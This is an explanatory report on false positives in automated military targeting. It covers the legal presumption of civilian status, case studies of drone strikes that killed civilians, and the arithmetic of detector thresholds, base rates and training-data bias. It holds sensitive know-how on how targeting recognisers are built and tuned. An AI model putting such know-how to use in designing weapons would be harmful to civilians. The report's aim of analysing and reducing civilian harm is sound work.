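# False positives in automated targeting: recognising protective markings and deferring to humans in doubtful cases

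## Distinction, doubt and the decision to strike

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, identify or attack targets in war. The term covers both a naval gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself and a program that ranks suspects for an intelligence officer. Any such system can produce a false positive, which means that it wrongly identifies a person or object as a lawful target. Human drone crews have killed civilians by making the same mistake, so it is useful to ask whether a machine would err as often as a human crew and how far better design could reduce its errors. Engineers and lawyers often propose three measures: training the machine to recognise protective markings such as the red cross, having it flag cases in which its evidence is weak, and having it check with a human before continuing.

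### The rule and its presumption

The law of war's rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States has not.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that a commander may attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, provided that the commander has tried to limit those deaths and they are not excessive relative to the military advantage. These deaths are not false positives, because in a false positive the crew hits what it aimed at, but that was never a lawful target.

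Two articles of the Protocol deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, that person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Nasu and Watts (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, found in the conference records that the delegates deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons. They wanted to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, and some wanted a sentence that a soldier could readily understand. Many lawyers still call both articles a presumption of civilian status.

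### How much doubt bars an attack

Few lawyers read Article 50(1) literally, which would forbid an attack on anyone about whom the slightest doubt remained. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, commanders should weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. In the *Galić* case of 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker, with the information then available, could reasonably believe that the target was a combatant. *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Radončić and Stanley-Ryan, 2025) compares the positions of states and scholars and finds little agreement beyond the points that the rule exists and that an attacker does not need "absolute conviction". Experts also disagree about whether the rule covers doubt over what a person is doing, or only doubt over who the person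 is.

For years, the United States denied that there was a presumption of protected status in customary law, which binds states through their settled practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Department of Defense stated this position in the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual and added that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. It reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective.

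*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) sets out wide limits on the new duty. Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", so long as they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. There is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". Speculation is not enough, however. In an example from the Manual that is important for drone strikes, a commander who knows only that someone is a man of military age does not know enough to attack. In its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the department stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

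Nasu and Watts object that the treaty rule applies only when there is doubt, whereas an American soldier must now start by treating everyone as a civilian and then reason towards a different conclusion, perhaps under fire. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, thinks the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters. Cox (2023), in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, argues that doubt is almost always present in targeting, so a lawyer who tells a commander to presume civilian status should be able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption, but cannot.

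Whether the presumption is customary law directly affects counterinsurgency, the fight against an armed group that lives among civilians and usually wears no uniform. Additional Protocol I governs international armed conflicts, and Nasu and Watts note that no treaty text contains the presumption for wars against insurgents. In those wars it binds an attacker only if it is also customary law, and they call its customary status unsettled. Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, holds that it is custom and welcomes the new Manual.

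Schmitt also gives the fullest account of how much doubt is too much. He rejects the idea of one fixed threshold. In his view the attacker balances the value of the target, if it is what it seems to be, against the harm of a mistake, so that a more valuable target justifies an attack under greater uncertainty. He offers no formula, but a crude one brings out what follows. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, V the value of striking it if it is, and H the harm done if it is not. The balance then favours an attack when pV is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

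p > H / (H + V).

If the value (V) and the harm (H) are equal, the attacker needs to be more than 50% sure. If the harm would be nine times the value, the threshold is 90%. If the value is four times the harm, the threshold drops to 20%, and the attacker may strike someone who is probably a civilian. That last result is hard to accept. The Manual sets no numerical minimum that would rule it out, but an earlier proposal, which Schmitt made in 2016 with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, would. They argued that the presumption of civilian status should hold wherever most of the evidence supports it, or where the officer is not "fairly confident" of having a lawful target.

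This vagueness may be tolerable for a human commander, but a program that sorts people into targets and non-targets needs a cut-off. Where the law gives no number, the designer or the user chooses one, often long before anyone knows the value of the target or the harm an error would cause.

### One strike, from detection to engagement

Schmitt gives a good example of a doubtful target, a person near a road with digging tools who may be about to bury a bomb or may be a farmer on the way to work. Suppose a drone's camera detects this person.

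The first step is to detect the figure in the video. Software can advise an analyst by marking moving figures, or it can replace the analyst and steer the camera from one figure to the next.

Distinction applies most directly at the identification stage, where the crew has to work out who the person is and what the person is doing. Most problems also start here. The US Manual lists precautions that fit this stage. The crew can check how reliable its information is, gather more by watching longer or from another aircraft, and compare the location with a no-strike list, a military database of places such as hospitals and schools that forces may not attack. It can sometimes also provoke a revealing reaction, for example when a warship orders a vessel to stop. A machine advises the crew if it gives the person a label and a score for the crew to consider, but replaces the crew if its label decides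 the identification.

A commander then decides whether to approve the attack, taking into account the bystanders as well as the target. Software can help by ranking targets or estimating damage. If no human approves the particular strike, the last human approval was in effect given when someone switched the weapon on and set its limits.

The last stage is engagement, the use of force itself. Time has passed since the identification, so the person with the tools may have left and someone else may have arrived. The Manual's precautions therefore include checking during the attack that the target is still the intended one, and reviewing older approvals when circumstances change. A machine may only guide a missile to the point the crew picked, or it may also pick the point.

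A machine can influence this decision without taking over any stage of it. The presumption no longer holds when the "available information" indicates a military objective, and Leins and Durham (2023) write in *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* that this information increasingly comes from private companies and from automated tools whose workings few people can question. If software produced the label "digging in a bomb", it supplied the evidence that overcame the presumption, even though a human gave the order.

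### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape or speed, and the weapon fires when the readings match a stored "target profile". The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence. Land mines and the guns that warships use to shoot down missiles meet the definition, but a missile that locks on to a target already chosen by a human does not.

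A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets while a human decides on the attack. The ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* finds much the same definition of autonomous weapons in American, ICRC and campaigners' texts, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon debate in which no one can agree on what the term means.

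According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and supervised by an operator who can intervene. A good record in those conditions would be poor evidence of how often such a weapon would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Most of the field evidence on identifying people concerns decision support, where it is hard to separate the human's errors from the software's.

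### Four outcomes

Each judgement about a possible target can turn out in one of four ways.

| | Judged a lawful target | Judged not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| **Really a lawful target** | Correct strike | Miss |
| **Really not a lawful target** | False positive | Correct restraint |

The table assumes that the attacker acts on the judgement. In practice, a commander may hold fire for other reasons, for instance because too many bystanders are nearby.

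For a given sensor and a given method, fewer false positives usually mean more misses. In an invented example, a program watches 1,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and scores each person's resemblance to a fighter. Fighters tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap, since some civilians carry rifles and some fighters do not. With a low cut-off, the program might pick out 80 fighters and 90 civilians. With a higher cut-off, it might pick out 50 fighters and 18 civilians. The higher cut-off reduces false positives from 90 to 18 but increases misses from 20 to 50, and the program is no better at telling the groups apart. To reduce both errors at once, the user needs better evidence, such as from a sharper camera, longer observation or a second source, or a better way of interpreting it.

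### Why counterinsurgency is hard

Between uniformed armies, identification is often a matter of recognising objects, such as a tank or an enemy uniform. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a fair case that machines can do this, and contrasts these wars with conflicts in which fighters avoid distinctive dress or take up arms only at particular moments. The ICRC's *Civilian person* defines a civilian in an internal conflict as anyone who belongs neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group, and a camera cannot detect membership. Civilians can also lose their protection from attack for as long as they participate directly in hostilities, though lawyers dispute what conduct counts. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation lists among the old dilemmas whether one person can be a protected farmer by day and a targetable fighter at night. If so, a correct identification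 can go out of date within hours, even though the person looks the same.

### What the three measures could change

Recognising protective markings adds evidence, so it can prevent some false positives without a stricter cut-off for everyone else. It does not help the farmer, who wears no marking. It can also lead to false protection, where a lawful target is spared because the machine or the human wrongly believes it is protected, for example when a fighter misuses a red cross.

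Flagging doubtful cases separates the machine's reliable judgements from its unreliable ones, but adds no evidence about the target. It helps only if most of the machine's errors are among the cases it flags, because confident mistakes pass without review. Asking a human can bring in new evidence or better judgement, but a person who looks at the same blurred video, with the machine's label already on it, may repeat the error.

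A fair comparison would therefore have the machine and human crews judge the same people through the same sensor, and would count both false positives and false negatives, since a machine that never fires has no false positives. It would also need a reliable count of the mistakes crews make now, which may be getting harder to obtain. The Intercept (2026) reported in July, citing a study of the Pentagon's main centre for preventing civilian casualties, that the department had cut the centre's staff and scrapped a database of civilian harm records.

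## How human drone crews mistake civilians for fighters

Much of what is known about how troops attack civilians by mistake comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works under contract for the US government. His studies there cover more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. He examines operations one at a time, works out what the people involved saw and believed, and looks for recurring errors.

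In a paper for CNA (2018), Lewis attributes about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops aimed at civilians because they took them for fighters. In the other common error, troops hit the fighters they aimed at but also killed civilians nearby whom nobody had noticed. Only misidentification is a false positive, and the two errors need different remedies, because better ways of telling civilians from fighters do not protect people whom no one has seen, such as a family inside a house.

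Lewis's figure counts casualties rather than strikes, and it covers snipers, soldiers and helicopter pilots as well as drone crews. It is also a share of the errors, so readers can't use it to work out how often crews judged correctly.

His examples show soldiers mistaking civilians for fighters on little evidence. On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for the previous week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four, so the soldiers had also miscounted. In February 2010, a US sniper shot a man who had climbed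 out of a ditch with what looked like a weapon in his hand. Afghan police stationed with the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Nine days after the sniper's mistake, US helicopters attacked three vehicles full of civilians in Uruzgan province. A Special Forces team had landed there early in the morning with Afghan soldiers and police to carry out a search. While waiting for daylight, they received intelligence that insurgents were about to attack. A Predator drone then picked up two SUVs driving south towards the team. Its crew, who according to CTV News were flying it from an air force base in Nevada, assumed the vehicles carried enemy forces.

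The drone followed the SUVs for about three and a half hours. They changed direction several times, a pickup truck joined them, and they stopped so the occupants could pray. By the end they had driven away from the team and were about 12 kilometres from it.

Imagery analysts at another site were watching the same video. Lewis recounts that they often described it differently from the Predator crew, in less aggressive terms, and told the crew that children were present. But the analysts could communicate with the team on the ground only through the Predator crew, and the ground team never heard about the children.

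The ground commander believed that insurgents were trying to outflank him, and helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at individual people. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running away, because in Afghanistan people dressed like that are usually women. The vehicles had been carrying more than 30 civilians. The attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

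Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, studied the real-time transcripts of the crews' conversations. He found that the crews needed three things before they could justify firing: weapons in the vehicles, "military-aged males" in the vehicles, and movement they could describe as "tactical manoeuvring" or "flanking". They looked for each of these and explained away signs of women and children. By describing its movement as "flanking", they could treat even a convoy that was driving away as one preparing to attack.

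Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" any information that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted two command posts for failing to analyse the crew's reports. In his view, the ground commander had shown patience but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The crew could have prevented the strike by passing on the report of children, the command posts by challenging the crew's account, and the commander by asking why his supposed attackers were leaving. The helicopter pilots stopped the attack only after the first salvo, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

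McHale blamed the disaster on shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and ordered new training, including standard terminology for use under stress. Holder thinks the problem was deeper. He argues that the crew had already settled on a strike and was collecting the facts that the rules required, though he does not claim it knew the people were civilians. In his view, the investigators treated most of this conduct as normal practice. If he is right, better training might only help crews go through the same checklist more smoothly. Holder concedes that he has a single case and nothing to compare it with, and Article 36, which published his report, campaigns for tighter limits on weapons. The handling of the analysts' report about children fits either explanation.

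### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The last US drone strike before American troops left Afghanistan hit a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. In a briefing for U.S. Central Command (2021), which he then led, General Kenneth McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike, commanders had received over 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. Some of it conflicted, but a recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Corolla.

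Up to six drones were watching a compound that commanders linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla drove up. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that controlled the attack, had drones follow the car for the next eight hours. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) describes the cell's reasoning, using internal documents that Central Command released after *The New York Times* sued for them.

| Time | What the cameras showed | What the strike cell inferred |
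|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | Two men get out at the compound and take a bag from a third | The men belong to the ISIS-K cell |
| During the day | The car makes many stops, and men get in and out | The driver is taking an evasive route, as ISIS-K does before attacks |
| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Men carefully load heavy-looking items into the boot | The items are explosives |
| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard, the gate shuts and a man walks up | This is the staging site, and the man is an accomplice |
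| 4:53 pm | A missile hits the car | |

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer who had worked for an aid organisation since 2006. He had loaded water containers into the car, and the courtyard belonged to a family home. The missile killed him and nine other people, seven of them children.

Some of the intelligence may have been sound. McKenzie maintained that the compound belonged to ISIS-K and pointed out that rockets came from it less than a day later. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and told reporters, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, that he thought the reasoning had failed in the inference that the intelligence was about "that house and that car". He also said the bag had attracted so much attention because the airport bomber had used a computer bag and the cell thought it was seeing another one.

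After commanders had approved the strike, a report came in that the attackers would wait until the next day, which would mean the threat was no longer imminent. According to Krebs, the team did not want to lose sight of the car and dismissed the report. She found no sign that anyone had checked the licence plate or tried to identify the driver. Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard, and an analyst who noticed movement from the house "did not have time to react". A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed the child at the time, CBS News reported in *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

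The strike cell could have called off the attack at any time before the launch. The drone crews had less influence because they could share their views only through a secure chat. Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing with the supporting teams, and a better check for civilians.

McKenzie said in the same briefing that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the cell had worked under "extreme time pressure". Both can be true, because the cell had eight hours to assess the car, but the car was in the courtyard for only two minutes before the missile hit. Someone had to find out in those two minutes who else was there.

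Said found no violation of the law of war, and *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, by Roll Call (2021), quotes him as blaming an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that press investigations gave compelling evidence that the team had not taken all feasible steps to avoid harm. Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that there is a problem with the methods behind the whole programme. The Uruzgan case partly supports this objection, because a different crew had also watched for hours and grown more confident in a mistaken judgement, eleven years earlier and in a rural area.

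### How crews become certain

In these two cases, longer observation failed to reduce errors largely because of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a car belongs to bombers. The analyst then sees five things: a bag, a detour, a heavy load, a motorcycle nearby and a closing gate. If each is as likely with an aid worker's car as with a bomber's, the odds should stay at 1 to 9. But if the analyst treats each as twice as likely with a bomber's car, the odds double five times, to 32 to 9, and the analyst becomes 78% sure. More hours of video would provide more such signs and make the analyst surer still.

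Confirmation bias can also lead a crew to dismiss a marking it has seen. Lewis describes two American A-10 pilots who found a convoy near Basra in March 2003 and noticed something orange on the vehicles. They wondered whether it was one of the panels that allied forces carried to prevent attacks by their own side, so they asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots concluded that the panels were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and killed a British soldier.

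When images are poor, crews rely more on what they expect to see. Krebs describes an Israeli attack in Gaza in January 2009. Soldiers had ordered about 100 members of the Al-Samouni family into one house, and five of the men came out to collect firewood. On a grainy drone image, the long pieces of wood looked like rocket-propelled grenades, and the attack that followed killed 21 people. A sharper image could have saved them, but so could a check with the battalion on the ground, which knew that the family was in the house.

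The angle and width of a drone's view also affect whether its crew can recognise civilians. In July 2014 an Israeli drone team saw several figures run into a compound by Gaza's harbour and judged them to be operatives of Hamas, the armed group that controlled Gaza. They were boys of 10 and 11. The attack killed four of them and injured four other children, although the team had seen only three or four figures. Krebs suggests that the team had zoomed in so far that it missed the children playing around them. Israeli officials later accepted that anyone on the ground could easily have seen that the targets were children, but argued that the drone team could not have seen this from the air. After the first missile, as the surviving boys fled, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about hitting civilians on the public beach. Krebs found no sign that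 anyone answered before the second missile killed three of the boys.

Live video can also distract people from other information. Krebs cites an experiment in which John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods had people manage a simulated emergency using continuous aerial images and spoken and written messages. Nearly all participants missed important changes that were in the messages but not in the images. The team in Kabul similarly dismissed a non-visual report that the attack would come a day later. The experiment supports this explanation of Kabul but does not prove it, because the participants were not drone crews choosing targets. Krebs also suspects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, since people may trust a video feed more than a colleague's message.

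A label can lead a crew to treat people as fighters before anyone has properly checked whether they are. "Military-aged male" describes a person's sex and apparent age, and the current US Manual does not allow an attack on that basis alone. In Uruzgan, however, it was one of the three requirements for a strike, so each man the crew identified made a strike more likely. A neutral count such as "three men, two children, others unclear" would have preserved the uncertainty as the report passed from one person to the next.

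Pressure can lead to mistakes even when it doesn't make people careless. One of the Kabul analysts recalled that the risk of failing to stop an attack "weighed heavily". On Schmitt's view of doubt, a crew that expects a bomb at a crowded airport may act on weaker evidence, so it will kill more civilians by mistake even if it has no bias and judges the stakes correctly.

### Operation Haymaker and the missing error rate

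The best-known figures on drone strikes that killed the wrong people come from Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against insurgent leaders in north-eastern Afghanistan. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked military documents about the campaign in *The Drone Papers*. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom only 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly 90% of the dead were not the intended targets.

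These are not false-positive rates, because people who were not the intended target could still be fighters. If a strike killed a wanted commander and four other people, it added four to the unintended dead whether they were his relatives or his armed companions, and armed companions would not be false positives. The military's label for the unintended dead, "enemies killed in action", does not distinguish the two cases either, because according to The Intercept's source, a man kept this label unless evidence emerged after his death that he was not a fighter.

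Calculating a false-positive rate requires knowing how many civilians the crews assessed and how many of those civilians they wrongly judged to be targets. No one publishes the number of civilians whom crews watched and left alone. The share of strikes that hit the wrong people would be easier to calculate, but that still requires identifying the dead, often in places that investigators cannot reach.

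The Kabul strike shows how uncertain the count of known errors is. Central Command acknowledged within hours that civilians might have died, but three days later General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called the attack a "righteous strike". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after *The New York Times* published its own investigation. A similar strike in a remote valley might still be recorded as a success. When the newspaper examined Pentagon casualty files for *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), Central Command replied that it investigates "each credible instance" of civilian harm, so the official total depends on which reports the military finds credible.

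Krebs acknowledges that she could study only cases that had gone wrong and on which the armed forces had released information. Crews may show just as much confirmation bias in strikes that hit the right people, and without records of those strikes no one can say how much the bias adds to the risk of error. Holder wants states to release transcripts of uneventful strikes for a similar reason.

Lewis recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake. He suggests that if autonomous weapons did so less often, the law's duty to take feasible precautions might favour using them. The comparison lacks an error rate for human crews, because investigations such as McHale's and Said's show how crews make mistakes without measuring how often they do.

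### Moving the checks earlier

There is better evidence that armed forces can reduce their mistakes. The Afghan government and the international force tried new approval rules in 2005 and new tactical directives in 2007 and 2008, but attacks that killed many civilians continued. In May 2009 at least 26 civilians died at Bala Baluk, by the American estimate. McChrystal took command soon afterwards and made protecting civilians a priority.

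The force began to consider the risk to civilians while planning operations. Planners might place snipers in key positions beforehand, for example, so that troops who came under fire would have less need to call for artillery or bombs. Commanders also made more use of "pattern of life" surveillance, which means watching a place with drones and other sources for long enough to learn what activity is normal there. If a crew knows that people cut grass on a ridge every morning, it is less likely to mistake them for an ambush.

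Lewis thinks these changes worked because they left troops with fewer decisions to make under pressure. He reports that the international force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, while its own casualties did not increase. Its military effectiveness did not appear to suffer, and in some settings it improved. If this is right, the force was telling civilians and fighters apart more accurately, and had not simply become more reluctant to shoot.

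The evidence compares periods before and after the reforms, but the war was also changing and several reforms came in together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Misidentification also continued after the reforms had begun, as in the attacks in Uruzgan and Kunar.

Telling civilians from fighters also takes time. McKenzie said that in Kabul the threat had seemed too urgent for his forces to establish a pattern of life, and that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard than "reasonable certainty". But urgent strikes in self-defence were common in the Afghan war. Lewis notes that because the insurgents wore no uniform, American forces often identified them by what looked like a hostile act or hostile intent, which they had to judge on the spot.

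## How an automated recogniser produces false positives

A program that searches drone video for targets sometimes mistakes harmless things for targets, even though it does not tire or panic. These errors can arise at any step between the camera and the label on the screen, and each step needs a different remedy.

### From image to label

A sensor turns a scene into a grid of numbers. In ordinary video the numbers record the colour and brightness of each point, or pixel, and in thermal video they record heat. A recogniser that works only from images has no other evidence, so it cannot use a radio message from troops who know which family is in the house.

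A detector then searches the grid for regions that may contain an object and draws a box around each. Most modern detectors are neural networks, programs that calculate their output using millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers collect images in which people have boxed and named the objects. A training program gradually adjusts the numbers until the network's boxes and names mostly match the ones people gave.

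For each box, the network calculates a score for every class it has learned. In an invented example it knows three classes, and a truck gets a raw score of 2.0 for "pickup with mounted gun", 1.0 for "ordinary pickup" and 0.1 for "background". Designers often convert raw scores into shares with the softmax formula, where z is the raw score of a class:

share of a class = e^z / (sum of e^z over all classes)

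Here the shares come to 66%, 24% and 10%. The formula only rescales the scores, so a 66% share does not necessarily mean that the program is right in 66% of such cases. The shares must also add up to 100%, so an object unlike anything in the training images, such as a pickup carrying a drainpipe, may still get a high share for one of the known classes.

The last step is to apply a threshold. The truck in the example gets the label "pickup with mounted gun" if the designer sets the threshold at 60%, but not at 70%. The operator may see only the label, with no sign of how close the decision was.

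With video, a program may repeat all these steps for every still image, or frame. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. In its first trials, in Somalia, the software found an object in some frames and not in others, so the labels flickered and the analysts soon stopped using it, as Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Designers can reduce flicker by requiring an object to appear in several successive frames. This removes errors caused by momentary noise, but not those caused by a lasting resemblance, such as a drainpipe that looks like a gun in every frame.

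The way the screen shows a detection can also make it harder for an analyst to check. Maven's developers had to choose between drawing a box around a person and putting a coloured blob on top. Manson pointed out to Hendrix that a blob could hide whatever the person was carrying on the shoulder, which the analyst would need to see to decide whether it was a weapon.

### Why most alarms can be false

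Suppose a program raises an alarm whenever it labels a vehicle as hostile. Its performance then depends on these rates:

sensitivity = hostile vehicles flagged / all hostile vehicles

false-alarm rate = civilian vehicles flagged / all civilian vehicles

precision = hostile vehicles flagged / all vehicles flagged

People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the program scans 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are hostile, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9 of the 10 hostile vehicles and about 50 of the 990 civilian ones. Of these roughly 59 alarms, 9 are correct, so the precision is about 15%. The other 85% are false, even though the program flags only 5% of civilian vehicles, because civilian vehicles far outnumber hostile ones.

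Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, does not show this. The program correctly judges 9 hostile vehicles and about 940 civilian ones, so its accuracy is about 95%. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would find none of the hostile vehicles.

The general formula uses the base rate b, the share of the watched vehicles that really are hostile:

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

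If sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, changing the base rate alone changes the precision enormously.

| Hostile vehicles among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A developer who tests the program on equal numbers of hostile and civilian vehicles will therefore measure a precision of 95%. If an army then uses it on roads where one vehicle in 100 is hostile, the precision falls to 15%, even though the program recognises each kind of vehicle as well as before.

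Precision is also the relevant figure for the legal question of doubt. If an officer knows only that the program flagged a vehicle, the probability that it is a lawful target is 15%, assuming that hostile vehicles are lawful targets. The crude balance between the value of a strike and the harm of a mistake required a probability above 20%, even when the value was four times the harm. An alarm could still be a reason to look more closely, and an officer who already has good grounds for suspecting a particular vehicle starts from a higher base rate.

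Some American planners use base rates to argue that autonomous weapons would be more acceptable at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes hearing the argument that once war has begun and civilian ships have had time to leave a section of sea, nearly everything left there is hostile, so a program that can detect only that something is there may be good enough. The arithmetic is right if the civilian ships have gone. Manson doubts that a war would match these assumptions, and notes that the planners would also have to keep their own vessels safe. In a counterinsurgency, civilians live where the fighting is, so the base rate of hostile targets stays low.

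Watching for longer can produce more false alarms. If the program judged each civilian vehicle ten times in a day, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, it would flag about 40% of them at least once. In practice, its errors would be less independent, because the same vehicle tends to look the same each time.

### What a stricter threshold does

If the designer raises the threshold so that the program flags only vehicles with very high scores, sensitivity might fall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. Among the same 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them hostile, the program would then raise 6 true alarms and about 5 false ones. Precision would rise from 15% to 55%, but the program would miss four hostile vehicles instead of one. With a looser threshold, the program might catch nearly all 10 but also flag 20% of the civilian vehicles, producing about 198 false alarms and a precision of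 about 5%.

These pairs of rates are invented, and designers can learn the real ones only by testing. But the formula gives the false-alarm rate they would need. At a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%, it must be below about 0.9% for more than half the alarms to be true. For nine alarms in ten to be true, it must be about 0.1%, or one false alarm among the 990 civilian vehicles.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Before Project Maven began, outside experts advised the Pentagon to find a problem in which lives were not at stake and "occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sorting drone video seemed to fit that description. If the program only points an analyst to a few seconds of footage, a false alarm wastes a little time and a miss may be worse, so a loose threshold makes sense. The same threshold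 becomes dangerous if someone later treats the labels as evidence for a strike.

### What the program learns from

A network learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including the wrong ones. Suppose analysts label 1,000 clips of men digging beside roads and wrongly mark 100 farmers as bomb-layers. A network that reproduced their labels perfectly would repeat all 100 mistakes. It would also score 100% in a test that used the same analysts' labels as the right answers, so the test would not reveal the mistakes.

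How serious this is depends on what the labels describe. Annotators can usually agree on whether an image contains a truck, and can check against other photographs, but they often cannot check whether a man in a video was a fighter. If engineers trained the program on records like those of Operation Haymaker, in which the dead remained "enemies killed in action" unless contrary evidence emerged, the program would learn to copy the assumption that they were enemies.

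Even a correct label may describe only an object's appearance. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a 2020 exercise in which American soldiers and marines used satellite images and an algorithm to identify a tank at an army base. The tank was inflatable, which was fine for an exercise, but it shows that an algorithm can recognise the outline of a tank without establishing that the object is a weapon.

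Labelling also takes a lot of work. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says that training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government and has run Maven's image recognition since 2023, plans to buy more than $700 million worth of labelling, according to its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Checking each label against independent evidence would add greatly to the cost at this scale.

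The choice of training images matters as much as their labels. Armed forces film what interests them, so their archives may contain thousands of images of military vehicles and few of farm trailers, water tankers or wedding convoys. A program trained on such an archive has few examples from which to learn how these differ from the military vehicles they resemble. If the developers draw their test images from the same archive, the test will also contain few wedding convoys, and they may not notice the problem. They need pictures of civilian things that look like targets, taken in the places and seasons where the program will operate. Adding many more pictures of tanks would not solve the problem.

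Collecting the missing images can be hard even for military objects. American developers cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, whereas driverless-car companies can send out more cars to film pedestrians. Some developers fill the gaps with artificial images generated from real ones. These can add new angles and lighting, but they cover only the conditions the developers expect the program to encounter.

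### New sensors, terrain and weather

A program may do well on images like those in its training data and badly on others. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former navy pilot, uses the term brittleness for an algorithm's failure to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. The standard example is a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed in 2021. Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

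The Air Force first tested an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. The program had to find one surface-to-surface missile, and it performed well when conditions were perfect. The testers then had it look for several missiles, using data from another sensor that viewed the scene from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while it reported 90% confidence. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

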